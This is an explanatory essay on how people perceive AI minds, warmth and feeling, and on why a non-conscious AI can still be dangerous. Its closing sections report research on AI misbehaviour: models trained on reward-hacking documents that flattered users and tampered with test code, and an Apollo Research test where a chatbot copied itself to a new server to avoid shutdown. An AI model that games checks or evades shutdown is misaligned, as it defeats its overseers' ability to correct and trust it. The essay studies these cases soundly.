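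Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgments. When respondents imagined that two characters had each caused a death, they tended to think the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82), while experience mattered little (0.22). When they imagined being forced to harm one of two characters, they found it more painful to harm the one with more experience (0.85), and agency mattered little (0.26). People can therefore blame a being that can think but not feel without worrying much about hurting it. These correlations come from only 13 characters, and Kismet was the only machine among them.

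### One dimension, or three, or five

Psychologists still disagree about how many dimensions mind perception has. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue for one. They had psychology undergraduates rate about 40 entities, from a rock and a chair to a whale, Siri and an adult human, and each student rated every entity on every capacity. In four studies of 37 to 156 students each, a single dimension, from no mind to a highly developed mind, explained 80% to 85% of the variation. On this view, people see a machine as having less mind than a person, but not a different kind. However, the students judged only a few capacities, and Tzelios and colleagues accept that a longer list might change the result. The first dimension was also by far the larger in the 2007 study, so part of the disagreement is over whether to keep a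 small second one.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object to the method of the 2007 study, in which each respondent compared many characters on one capacity. This shows how people sort beings, but not how they think the parts of a mind fit together. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the procedure, they obtained the same two dimensions. They then asked about 400 people to rate either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, repeated that study, and later extended it to 21 entities, including a stapler, a goat and a child.

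Three groups of capacities emerged each time, called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger, pain and tiredness, heart includes pride, guilt and telling right from wrong, and mind includes seeing, remembering and working towards a goal. Participants readily agreed that robots can see and sense temperature, which are both kinds of experience, but denied that they have free will or know right from wrong. In these terms, the cold machine of popular imagination has a mind but no body or heart. In the comparisons of beetles and robots, people who thought a being could do computations tended to deny that it could feel hunger or pain. This tendency was weaker across the 21 entities.

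In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) criticises the original agency dimension for mixing planning and self-control with less obviously related abilities, such as memory and recognising emotions. Some capacities, including consciousness, also fitted both original dimensions almost equally well. Malle's own studies produced three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", which includes perceiving, learning and communicating. When he asked 159 people which capacities they would want a home or military robot to have, he found five dimensions. Pleasant feelings separated from unpleasant ones, and moral understanding from social understanding. The split between feelings makes sense if people would like a household robot to feel gratitude but not anger.

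The original questions may also have been unfair to machines, because someone who senses a mind in a robot can hardly express this by saying that it gets hungry. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, therefore used a rating scale that did not ask about capacities directly. They still found two dimensions, "emotion" and "intelligence", which corresponded to experience and agency.

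Most of these accounts separate bodily sensation from cognition, though they differ in other ways. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of what American adults think babies and children can feel and do, found the same separation and cites evidence for it in diverse cultures. This separation is probably the best explanation that doesn't depend on fiction for why people see machines as thinking but not feeling. People associate feelings such as pain and hunger with living bodies, which machines lack, but they can watch a machine calculate, remember and answer.

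The 2007 finding about experience also holds for recent systems. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The system rated highest for experience was Jennie, a robot dog, and it still scored far below an ant. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. They rated all 14 systems above inanimate objects for agency, but ratings of agency have varied more between studies than ratings of experience. Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee for agency in 2007, whereas in a later study that Ladak and colleagues summarise, eight real machines, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, all ranked below a frog. The two studies used different questions and machines, so this does not show that people came to see robots as having less agency.

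### Seeing a person, and a cold one

People who deny that machines have feelings still apologise to them, shout at them and give them names. Attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007) proposes a theory of why people do this on some occasions and not others, and gives three conditions that make it more likely.

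The first condition is that knowledge about people comes readily to mind and seems to apply. A device with a face or a voice would encourage this. The second is a wish to deal effectively with the world, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Waytz's later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, describes this as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. Someone whose printer stops for no visible reason may think it is being stubborn, because that offers an explanation. The third is a lack of connection with other people, so a lonely person should be more inclined to treat a machine as company.

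People can anthropomorphize a machine by attributing intentions to it without also attributing emotions. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, can predict its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, but supposing that it is sad would not help. This pattern fits the moderate agency and very low experience that respondents attributed to the robot Kismet.

Epley and colleagues treat dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to people, as the inverse of anthropomorphism. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes an animalistic form, which likens people to irrational animals, from a mechanistic form, which likens them to unfeeling machines. Weisman and colleagues suggest that the mechanistic form may involve stressing a person's mind at the expense of their body and heart. People who call someone a machine usually mean that the person lacks warmth, not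 intelligence, as Nathanael did in *The Sandman* when he called his sensible fiancée a lifeless automaton.

Together, these two theories explain how people can treat a machine as a social partner and still call it cold. People have reasons to treat a machine as a person when it talks and pursues goals, but it resembles the sort of person they already describe as mechanical. The two attitudes are consistent, just as someone can be polite to an official they find heartless.

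Comparisons with machines may also change how people see each other. In experiments reported by PsyPost, a psychology news site, people who saw an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities afterwards dehumanised other people more. When the robot had superhuman abilities, participants instead saw people as more human. Turkle thought the children she studied were defining people by contrast with computers, and the second result suggests that adults do too, at least when the machine seems clearly different from them.

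### Warmth and competence

When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means well and whether they can act on their intentions. Psychologists call these qualities warmth and competence. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people tend to protect those who are warm but not competent, such as babies, and to fear those who are competent but not warm, such as killer robots.

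The everyday word "cold" can mean a lack of feeling or a lack of goodwill, so people can easily confuse the two without noticing. A person may reasonably believe that a computer feels nothing and then conclude that it must be indifferent or hostile to people's interests. This doesn't follow, because experience (the capacity to feel) is distinct from warmth (goodwill toward others). A jealous rival has plenty of feelings but little goodwill, and a thermostat does nothing against its owner even though it has no feelings.

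McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, applied this theory to AI systems in nine studies with 3,300 participants. McKee worked at the AI company DeepMind. The first three studies, with only 30 people each, compared a virtual assistant, a recommender system and a game-playing program with ordinary tools with similar uses. Participants were more likely to say that the AI systems had intentions and a mind of their own. They also thought it more appropriate to be polite to the AI systems, but felt no more grateful to them than to the tools.

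McKee and colleagues then asked people to describe various systems in their own words. About a tenth of what participants wrote concerned warmth and slightly more concerned competence, although they hadn't been asked about either. In a further study, 154 people rated real systems on five-point scales and, on average, found them more competent than warm. How warm a system seemed depended partly on the job it did. Virtual assistants such as Siri averaged 3.11 for warmth and game-playing programs 2.66, although their competence ratings were almost the same, at 3.68 and 3.65.

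The next two studies tested what causes these impressions by varying descriptions of fictional systems. About 900 people read about a system described as finding it rewarding either to help them or to pursue another goal, such as beating them at a game. The helpful version made people see slightly more overlap between the system's interests and their own, and those who saw more overlap rated the system as warmer. Another 900 or so read about a system that either acted on its own initiative or waited for a prompt. People saw the system as more autonomous when it acted on its own initiative, and those who saw more autonomy also saw more competence.

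In the last study, 1,040 participants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for money with an AI system. Each player received ten tokens per round and could give any number to the other, who received five times as many. A player always earned more by keeping everything, but if both gave everything away, each finished the round with 50 tokens instead of 10. McKee and colleagues had trained some AI players to be more aligned with their human partner than others, by giving the partner's score more weight in their reward. Participants rated the most aligned players 3.08 for warmth in the first round and the least aligned 2.26, and the effect grew after they had seen how the systems played. In the first round, people gave more tokens to a player they thought warm, while its apparent competence made no reliable difference. By the second round, perceived warmth and competence both affected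 how much people gave.

People in these studies were responding to something important, since a system's reward strongly affects whether it will act in their interests. But the experimenters had told them truthfully what the reward was, and they then saw the results in the game. Ordinary users mostly see a system's manner, so the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users would probably have seemed warm whatever its training had rewarded.

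McKee and colleagues mainly studied older kinds of AI. Two later studies suggest that the same dimensions still matter. *The silicon service spectrum* compared chatbots based on language models and again found that people judge them mainly by warmth and competence. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested trust directly with 400 American adults. Each participant had ten tokens and could send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could then return any number of them.

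Samson and Zaleskiewicz told participants that the other player was either a human or an AI agent, with a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. They varied warmth by describing the player as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. Warmth mattered more when the player was an AI, although they had expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI. Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to a partner of either kind, but 4.9 to a human opponent and 3.5 to an AI opponent. The statistical evidence that warmth matters more for AI is modest, and the result comes from one round of one game.

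Samson and Zaleskiewicz relate this distrust to the fear of machines that pursue their own goals, though they have not yet tested that explanation. Alternatively, people may expect even a selfish human, but not a machine, to return something out of guilt or decency. In the experiment, "warmth" meant wanting what was best for the other player. People found an AI with that aim as trustworthy as a human, without any claim that it could feel.

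### Machines that decide about lives

Feeling may matter more in moral decisions. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), told 242 people in the United States and Canada that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half that a computer program would. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, with an average of 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. Further studies found a similar aversion to machines that decide about parole, medical treatment or military strikes.

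Participants still preferred a human when Bigman and Gray told them that the decision had turned out well, so their aversion to machines making decisions was not just an expectation of mistakes. The aversion was statistically linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel. However, it did not fall when Bigman and Gray increased a machine's apparent capacity for experience, which counts against a simple version of their explanation. Limiting the machine to giving advice did reduce the aversion. Emphasising its expertise also helped, but only when the researchers made its advantage over humans especially obvious.

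Few people had ridden in a driverless car when this research was done, so the ratings may have changed since. Ladak and colleagues' 2025 survey asked how responsible machines are for harm, not whether they should make such decisions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest of the 14 AI systems on a combined measure of responsibility and wrongdoing. Its score was about the same as a chimpanzee's but lower than a corporation's or an adult human's. People can evidently blame a machine that they think has almost no feelings, as the link between agency and punishment in the 2007 study would predict. Ladak and colleagues worry that blaming the machine could lead people to hold the company that made it less responsible.

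### Five reasons to resist

A lack of feeling is only one of the things that put people off AI. *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and groups the reasons under five headings: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. Haslam, whose theory of dehumanisation also contrasts people with machines, co-wrote the review. His *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023) explains each reason for general readers and suggests how to reduce it.

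People find AI systems opaque because they don't know how the systems reach their answers. A clear explanation helps, but a very simple one can make people less willing to follow a system's advice, because the system then seems too simple for the task. People also see AI as emotionless, so they doubt that it can write music or give dating advice. Designers can respond by giving the system a face and a name, or by presenting the task as less emotional, for instance by saying that the dating advice comes from personality test scores. Finally, people see machines as rigid, unable to learn or adapt to individuals. Haslam thinks this belief probably comes from older technology, and notes that people use a system more when its makers call it "machine learning" instead of an "algorithm".

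Autonomy raises almost the opposite concern, since people fear a system that acts independently of them. Giving users some control reduces this fear, but too much can make the system's decisions worse. The last reason is group membership. People resist AI because it is not human, and Haslam considers this resistance difficult to overcome.

The same person can hold several of these beliefs, and a remedy for one may strengthen another. Showing that a system learns from experience makes it seem less rigid, but could also make it seem less controllable. The review starts from cases where AI is beneficial and asks how to overcome resistance to it, though it acknowledges that the remedies carry risks. Some of the five reasons are better guides to danger than others. The belief that a modern AI system cannot adapt is usually false, but developers really cannot fully explain how their systems reach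 particular answers, and a system acting without supervision can do more harm before anyone stops it. If a product's friendly face makes someone drop those last two worries, that person still has no new information about its safety.

### When machines seem to feel

*Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) examines the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot seems too human. Gray and Wegner suspected that such robots disturb people because they appear to have minds, and asked which part of the mind was responsible. According to Weisman and colleagues' summary, robots became unsettling when people saw more experience in them, but not when they saw more agency. This suggests that people expect a machine to think but are uneasy when it seems to feel, so coldness is not the only thing that bothers them about machines.

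Weisman and colleagues propose a refinement, which they have not tested. People already accept that robots can see and sense temperature, so those forms of experience may not bother them. They may instead be disturbed by signs of a heart or a body, such as pride or pain. If so, designers would have a hard balance to strike, because the face and friendly voice that Haslam recommends to make machines seem less emotionless could also suggest the feelings that people find eerie in a machine.

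The 2012 finding predates modern chatbots, and it concerns unease rather than fear of harm. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, sentience had no consistent direct effect on fear of harm. A machine's lack of feelings can also be an advantage. Haslam cites research in which people seeking medication for a sexually transmitted disease preferred using an AI tool because they thought it would judge them less than a person would. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes newer research suggesting that users like AI with more personality but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic.

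## Whether the cold image has survived the chatbots

When psychologists asked people about the robot Kismet in 2007, hardly any respondents could have had a long conversation with a machine. By 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Chatbots are talkative, patient and quick to apologise, so if people thought machines were cold only because they knew them from films, that image should be fading.

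### What 11,790 metaphors showed

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the cold image has survived chatbots. The researchers asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", and gathered 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024. After discarding unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only 2% compared AI to a friend, 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

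To measure attitudes that people might not state directly, Cheng and colleagues calculated scores from the wording. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each sentence. The score is log(P(he or she) / P(it)), where P is the probability of the pronoun. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like.

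The warmth score depends on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Cheng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of words that earlier research had linked to warmth, then subtracted the average for words linked to coldness. The result is a direction from cold to warm. Each metaphor's score, between -1 and 1, shows how closely its embedding points in that direction. They calculated competence the same way.

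On average, every type of metaphor was on the competent side, and all except the thief were also on the warm side. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period and the average warmth score by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a teacher, friend, assistant, child or god became more common, while those to a computer or search engine became rarer.

These results are evidence against the idea that Americans see AI as hostile, but they are weaker evidence on whether people think it has feelings. The 41% is growth in a score based on word associations, not in the number of people who find AI warm. The scoring is also crude. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be loving but might suddenly bite, and this counted as warm, while a detective who collects clues counted as cold. Several comparisons in apparently friendly categories still describe the familiar unfeeling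 machine: a genius friend without much emotional capacity, a god that lacks empathy, a brain that works without emotions. Comparisons to robots, including the Terminator, also became more common during the period.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but may have differed in other ways. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 people from a more representative sample in late 2024. Of the Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. Prolific users also saw less mind in AI and felt less threatened by it. The levels that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for the whole country. The trend is harder to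 dismiss, although it could partly reflect Prolific users' growing experience with chatbots.

The metaphors also helped predict who trusted AI. Demographic differences and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphor types and scores raised this to 21%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Comparisons to a friend, teacher, assistant or library also went with greater trust, apparently because they implied warmth and competence. The survey can't show whether a warm image makes people trust AI or whether people who already trust it choose warmer comparisons.

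Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't extend the trend. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in December 2022. But people still trust machines more with facts than with morals. In a spring 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47% of American citizens trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

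### Does ChatGPT feel anything?

The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has asked about machine minds directly since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans in the 2021 and 2023 surveys rated AI's capacity to think far above its capacity to feel. They rated language models' capacity to feel even lower than that of AI in general, but gave the models 51 out of 100 for being friendly with humans.

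In 2023 a fifth of respondents believed that some existing AI was sentient, and a tenth believed that ChatGPT was. In the representative sample from late 2024, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't, and 38% were unsure. So while metaphors for AI became warmer, there is no sign that belief in machine feelings spread.

Other surveys seem to show that the belief is much more widespread. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds of 300 Americans surveyed by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Those who used it more were more likely to think so. Using ChatGPT may have persuaded them, or people who sense a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

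The follow-up shows that "some degree" of consciousness can mean very little. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100. A rating of 1 meant that it clearly had no conscious experiences, and 43% chose it. The other 57% allowed at least some possibility, but the median rating was 6. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning and planning and 12 for states such as happiness, fear and guilt. Most people in the survey did not regard ChatGPT as a feeling being.

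The comparison of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues also shows differences between machines. Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher for feeling than ChatGPT, although both scored very low. For responsibility and wrongdoing, ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat and Replika scored higher, but both scored lower than the Tesla car, which does not make friendly conversation. Participants saw only a picture and a two-sentence description of each system, and the description of Replika mentioned emotional support. Talking to Replika for an evening might change their ratings more than reading a description does.

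In an experiment that Ladak and colleagues summarise, people rated ChatGPT higher for both planning and feeling after seeing its answers to just three short prompts. Conversation provides signs of a mind that a description cannot. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotional language and apparent self-reflection suggested consciousness more strongly than knowledge did. But the same sign made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less, so a chatbot that talks about its inner life may move some readers and seem fake to others.

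### Compassion without a person

People can find a reply compassionate without deciding whether its author feels anything. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences and rated replies written by an AI or a person. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line workers and even when they knew who had written each reply.

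The participants were judging replies to someone else's troubles. Written replies also suit a chatbot, which can produce a long, attentive answer without running short of time or patience, whereas a crisis worker may have other callers waiting. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites research showing a similar preference in medicine, where people found advice from AI more trustworthy and satisfying than advice written by doctors, whether or not the AI's advice was correct.

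Knowing that a machine wrote something still makes it seem less caring. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants read replies written by an AI, but some were told that a person had written them. Those who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Even suspecting that a supposedly human author had used AI made a reply seem less empathic.

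These findings are compatible. Good wording can make an AI's reply more appealing than an average human one, while the AI label takes away some of that appeal. The label matters most when a reply shares someone's feelings, which people believe a machine cannot do.

### AI in general and the chatbot someone uses

One explanation for the mixed evidence is that people judge AI in general more harshly than the chatbot they use themselves, much as voters can despise politicians but like their local representative. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. But most users spoke well of their own experience, mentioning that chatbots had helped them learn or given better advice than family or friends might have. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that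 more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social or mental health support.

These answers are consistent, since someone can benefit from a chatbot and still worry about what it will do to lonelier people, or to society over 20 years. They show that a poll about "AI" may be a poor measure of how people feel towards the chatbot on their phone.

This explanation works for friendliness but not for feeling. If familiarity had made people see chatbots as feeling beings, the AIMS respondents should have rated language models above AI in general for feeling, but they rated them lower. Perhaps "AI" reminds people of film robots that have emotions. The evidence makes more sense if people separate goodwill from feeling, as psychologists separate warmth from experience. They can then see ChatGPT as fairly friendly and almost entirely unfeeling, which is roughly how they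 describe it. Chatbots have weakened the image of a hostile or indifferent machine, at least for the chatbots themselves, but the image of an unfeeling machine has survived.

### How well either image fits

Language models learn to predict words from human writing, which includes condolence letters, love poems and family quarrels as well as textbooks, so they learn emotional language from the start. Early versions of ChatGPT could write a touching eulogy but often failed at long multiplication, the reverse of what someone who imagined AI as Mr Spock would expect.

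A chatbot's fluency can't settle whether it feels anything, because a model trained on human writing would produce convincing expressions of sadness whether or not it felt sad. Most experts deny that current systems are conscious, according to Colombatto, though researchers still dispute the matter.

The warm image misleads in a different way. Developers deliberately train chatbots to be friendly, so a friendly manner mainly shows that this training worked and is weak evidence about what else the system has learned to pursue. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it was too agreeable. The same underlying model can also write the lines of a kind nurse or a murderous computer, depending on its instructions and further training.

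People nevertheless seem to treat a machine's friendliness as a sign that its goals are safe, though the two are different. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,099 American adults rated how far language models had each of 14 capacities. Respondents who rated the models as friendly also tended to rate them as rational and as keeping to goals that are safe for humans. Ratings of seeking power and having their own motives formed a second group, and ratings of feelings formed a third.

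### When stories about AI become training data

Language models learn from text that includes the stories of HAL and Skynet and decades of essays about how AI might turn on people. Some researchers suspect this material could help produce the behaviour it describes. If most of the AI characters in a model's training data deceive their makers, deception becomes a more plausible continuation of a text about an AI assistant. This could happen without the model resenting anyone or wanting to imitate a villain.

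Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested a related idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers generated one set of documents stating that Anthropic's model, Claude, often does this, and another stating that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and sometimes tampered with the code that tested their work. Further training of the kind commercial models receive removed the most serious of these behaviours.

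In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further by training models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training the models to be chat assistants weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

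These experiments are good evidence that descriptions of AI can influence how AI behaves, but they don't show that *The Terminator* has made any commercial system dangerous. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were much smaller than the leading ones, the added documents were written for the purpose, and a model may choose differently in a written scenario than it does with real tools. Their largest result came from adding good examples rather than removing bad ones, so a developer could counteract hostile stories even if people keep telling them.

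The experiments make it harder to dismiss the image of the cold or hostile machine as simply false. An idea that began in fiction might become slightly more accurate because systems learn from that fiction. Even so, a model that learned deceptive behaviour from its training data could keep its pleasant manner.

### Does human-likeness make AI seem safer?

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people who attributed more mind to language models saw less existential risk from AI and felt less threatened by it. However, the survey's measure of mind included being friendly and keeping to safe goals. People who rated the models highly on those traits would naturally worry less, so part of the correlation was built into the measure. The correlation also can't show which belief came first. In the experiments on autonomy and sentience, participants felt more threatened by an AI described as acting on its own.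 Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore reassure or alarm people, depending on whether they imagine that mind as considerate or independent.

Colombatto and colleagues studied both what people said about ChatGPT and whether they followed its advice. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling followed it slightly less often. The study found strong evidence against the idea that believing ChatGPT was conscious made people more willing to take its advice. Yet people who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general. An impression of consciousness may therefore affect what people say about a chatbot more than whether they rely on it,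 at least for factual questions with nothing at stake.

Reani and colleagues asked 1,256 people, most of them American, to imagine investing money and consult a chatbot that recommended an investment. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot with a number, and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. The friendly style did the most to make it seem human. The photograph had a small effect, and the name had none.

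Participants who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence saw less risk in following its advice. But human-likeness also had a small direct association with seeing more risk. Reani and colleagues say in their summary that emotional trust, the sense that the adviser cared, reduces perceived risk, but their detailed results link it to slightly higher perceived risk or to no reliable difference.

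The balance depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who rated their knowledge low, seeing the chatbot as one point more human on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.09 points less perceived risk through greater trust in its competence, with no reliable direct effect. Among those who rated their knowledge high, the reduction through trust was only 0.06 points, and a direct increase of 0.16 points outweighed it. These effects are small and come from comparing participants' impressions. The randomly assigned designs changed how human the chatbot seemed but did not reliably change trust.

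Participants in that experiment were asked whether they would follow a piece of investment advice, so their answers are only weak evidence about fear of AI as a whole. The answers do suggest that people who knew little about finance were the most exposed to an adviser's misleading manner. They were the least able to check the recommendation, and they were the group in which a human-like adviser was associated with a lower sense of risk.

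## The belief that an AI must be conscious or hostile to be dangerous

Many people think that AI feels nothing, and some conclude from this that it can't be dangerous. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collects examples from a 2023 survey in which Americans read a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One person who disagreed wrote that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over, because it doesn't experience emotion. Another didn't see AI as much of a problem because they didn't think it could be conscious.

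Neither of them spelled out the argument, but presumably it is that large-scale harm requires a will, a will requires consciousness, and AI has no consciousness, so it is safe, or at least no more dangerous than the people who use it. Other people accept the first two premises but expect AI to become conscious. They think it is safe today and will become dangerous when that happens, as Radius did in *R.U.R.* In a related version of the argument, a machine would harm people only if it hated them.

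Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) states the underlying intuition: "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." The essay argues that today's AI systems have no desires, so people have no reason to fear that an AI will develop a will to live and destroy them to avoid being shut down. This is a more careful version of what the two survey respondents wrote, so the belief isn't confined to people who know little about AI.

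### Harm, will and consciousness

The first premise is false as stated, because floods and epidemics kill many people without wanting anything. A threat doesn't need a will to work around people's precautions, either. Bacteria evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another because the ones that happen to survive a drug are the ones that multiply. This answers a possible reply from the premise's defenders, that people can build a dam against a flood but fear an AI would work around their precautions.

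The third premise, that AI has no consciousness, is the one most experts accept for current systems. But it is reassuring only to people who already accept the other two.

The second premise is that only a conscious being can pursue an aim. It seems natural because wanting and feeling occur together in people. For some people it may even be true by definition. In a pilot study, Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 Americans which capacities they associate with sentience. The participants stressed feelings such as pain and pleasure, but also included free will. Someone with that concept of sentience will take "AI is not sentient" to mean "AI can't decide to do anything".

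### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reply is *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012). Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out which means will achieve an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls the two "orthogonal" because he pictures them as axes of a graph, at right angles to each other. A very intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

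Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give an AI whatever goal they chose.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom considers possible. Bostrom answers that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on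 a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly around it, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. It also argues that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, they can give it any of a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they create.

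If the thesis is right, a dangerous machine doesn't have to be hostile. The sand counter isn't hostile to anyone, and would cause harm only if people or their property got in the way of its counting. But the thesis doesn't mention consciousness, so it takes an extra step to refute the premise that a dangerous machine must be conscious. Bostrom supplies part of that step when he allows for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it resembles human beliefs or desires. Such a system would search through possible plans and carry out the one that scored best.

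If planning as well as a human does requires consciousness, the second premise is true, but the argument still doesn't show that AI is safe. An AI that plans this well would be conscious, so the third premise would be false for exactly the systems that people worry about. If planning this well doesn't require consciousness, an AI could do it without being conscious. Either way, the argument works only if AI never becomes good at planning, which is a claim about its abilities rather than about whether it can feel.

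### Copying itself for the sake of renewable energy

A test by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines AI models for dangerous behaviour, shows how a goal can lead to alarming behaviour without any feeling. Quanta Magazine, drawing on the transcripts, reports that the researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy worldwide over the long term and to treat nothing else as important. They also gave it a company email saying that the firm had dropped this aim and was going to shut the chatbot down. The email explained how the chatbot might copy itself to the new server, and the chatbot did so.

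Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself. He concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine objects that the chatbot didn't care about being shut down until a human told it to care.

Both descriptions include more psychology than the case needs. The chatbot had an assigned goal, information that the shutdown would end work on that goal, and a way to avoid the shutdown. Anyone who knew those three facts could have predicted the copying as a step towards the goal, without supposing that the chatbot feared dying or resented the company.

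Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so self-preservation is a case of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He dislikes the word "drive" here because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Most people file their tax returns, he points out, not because they have a drive to do it but because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He adds that a software agent might not need any particular copy of itself to survive, as long as something continued to pursue its goal. Self-preservation of this kind differs from the human fear of death, and someone watching an AI for signs of that fear could miss it.

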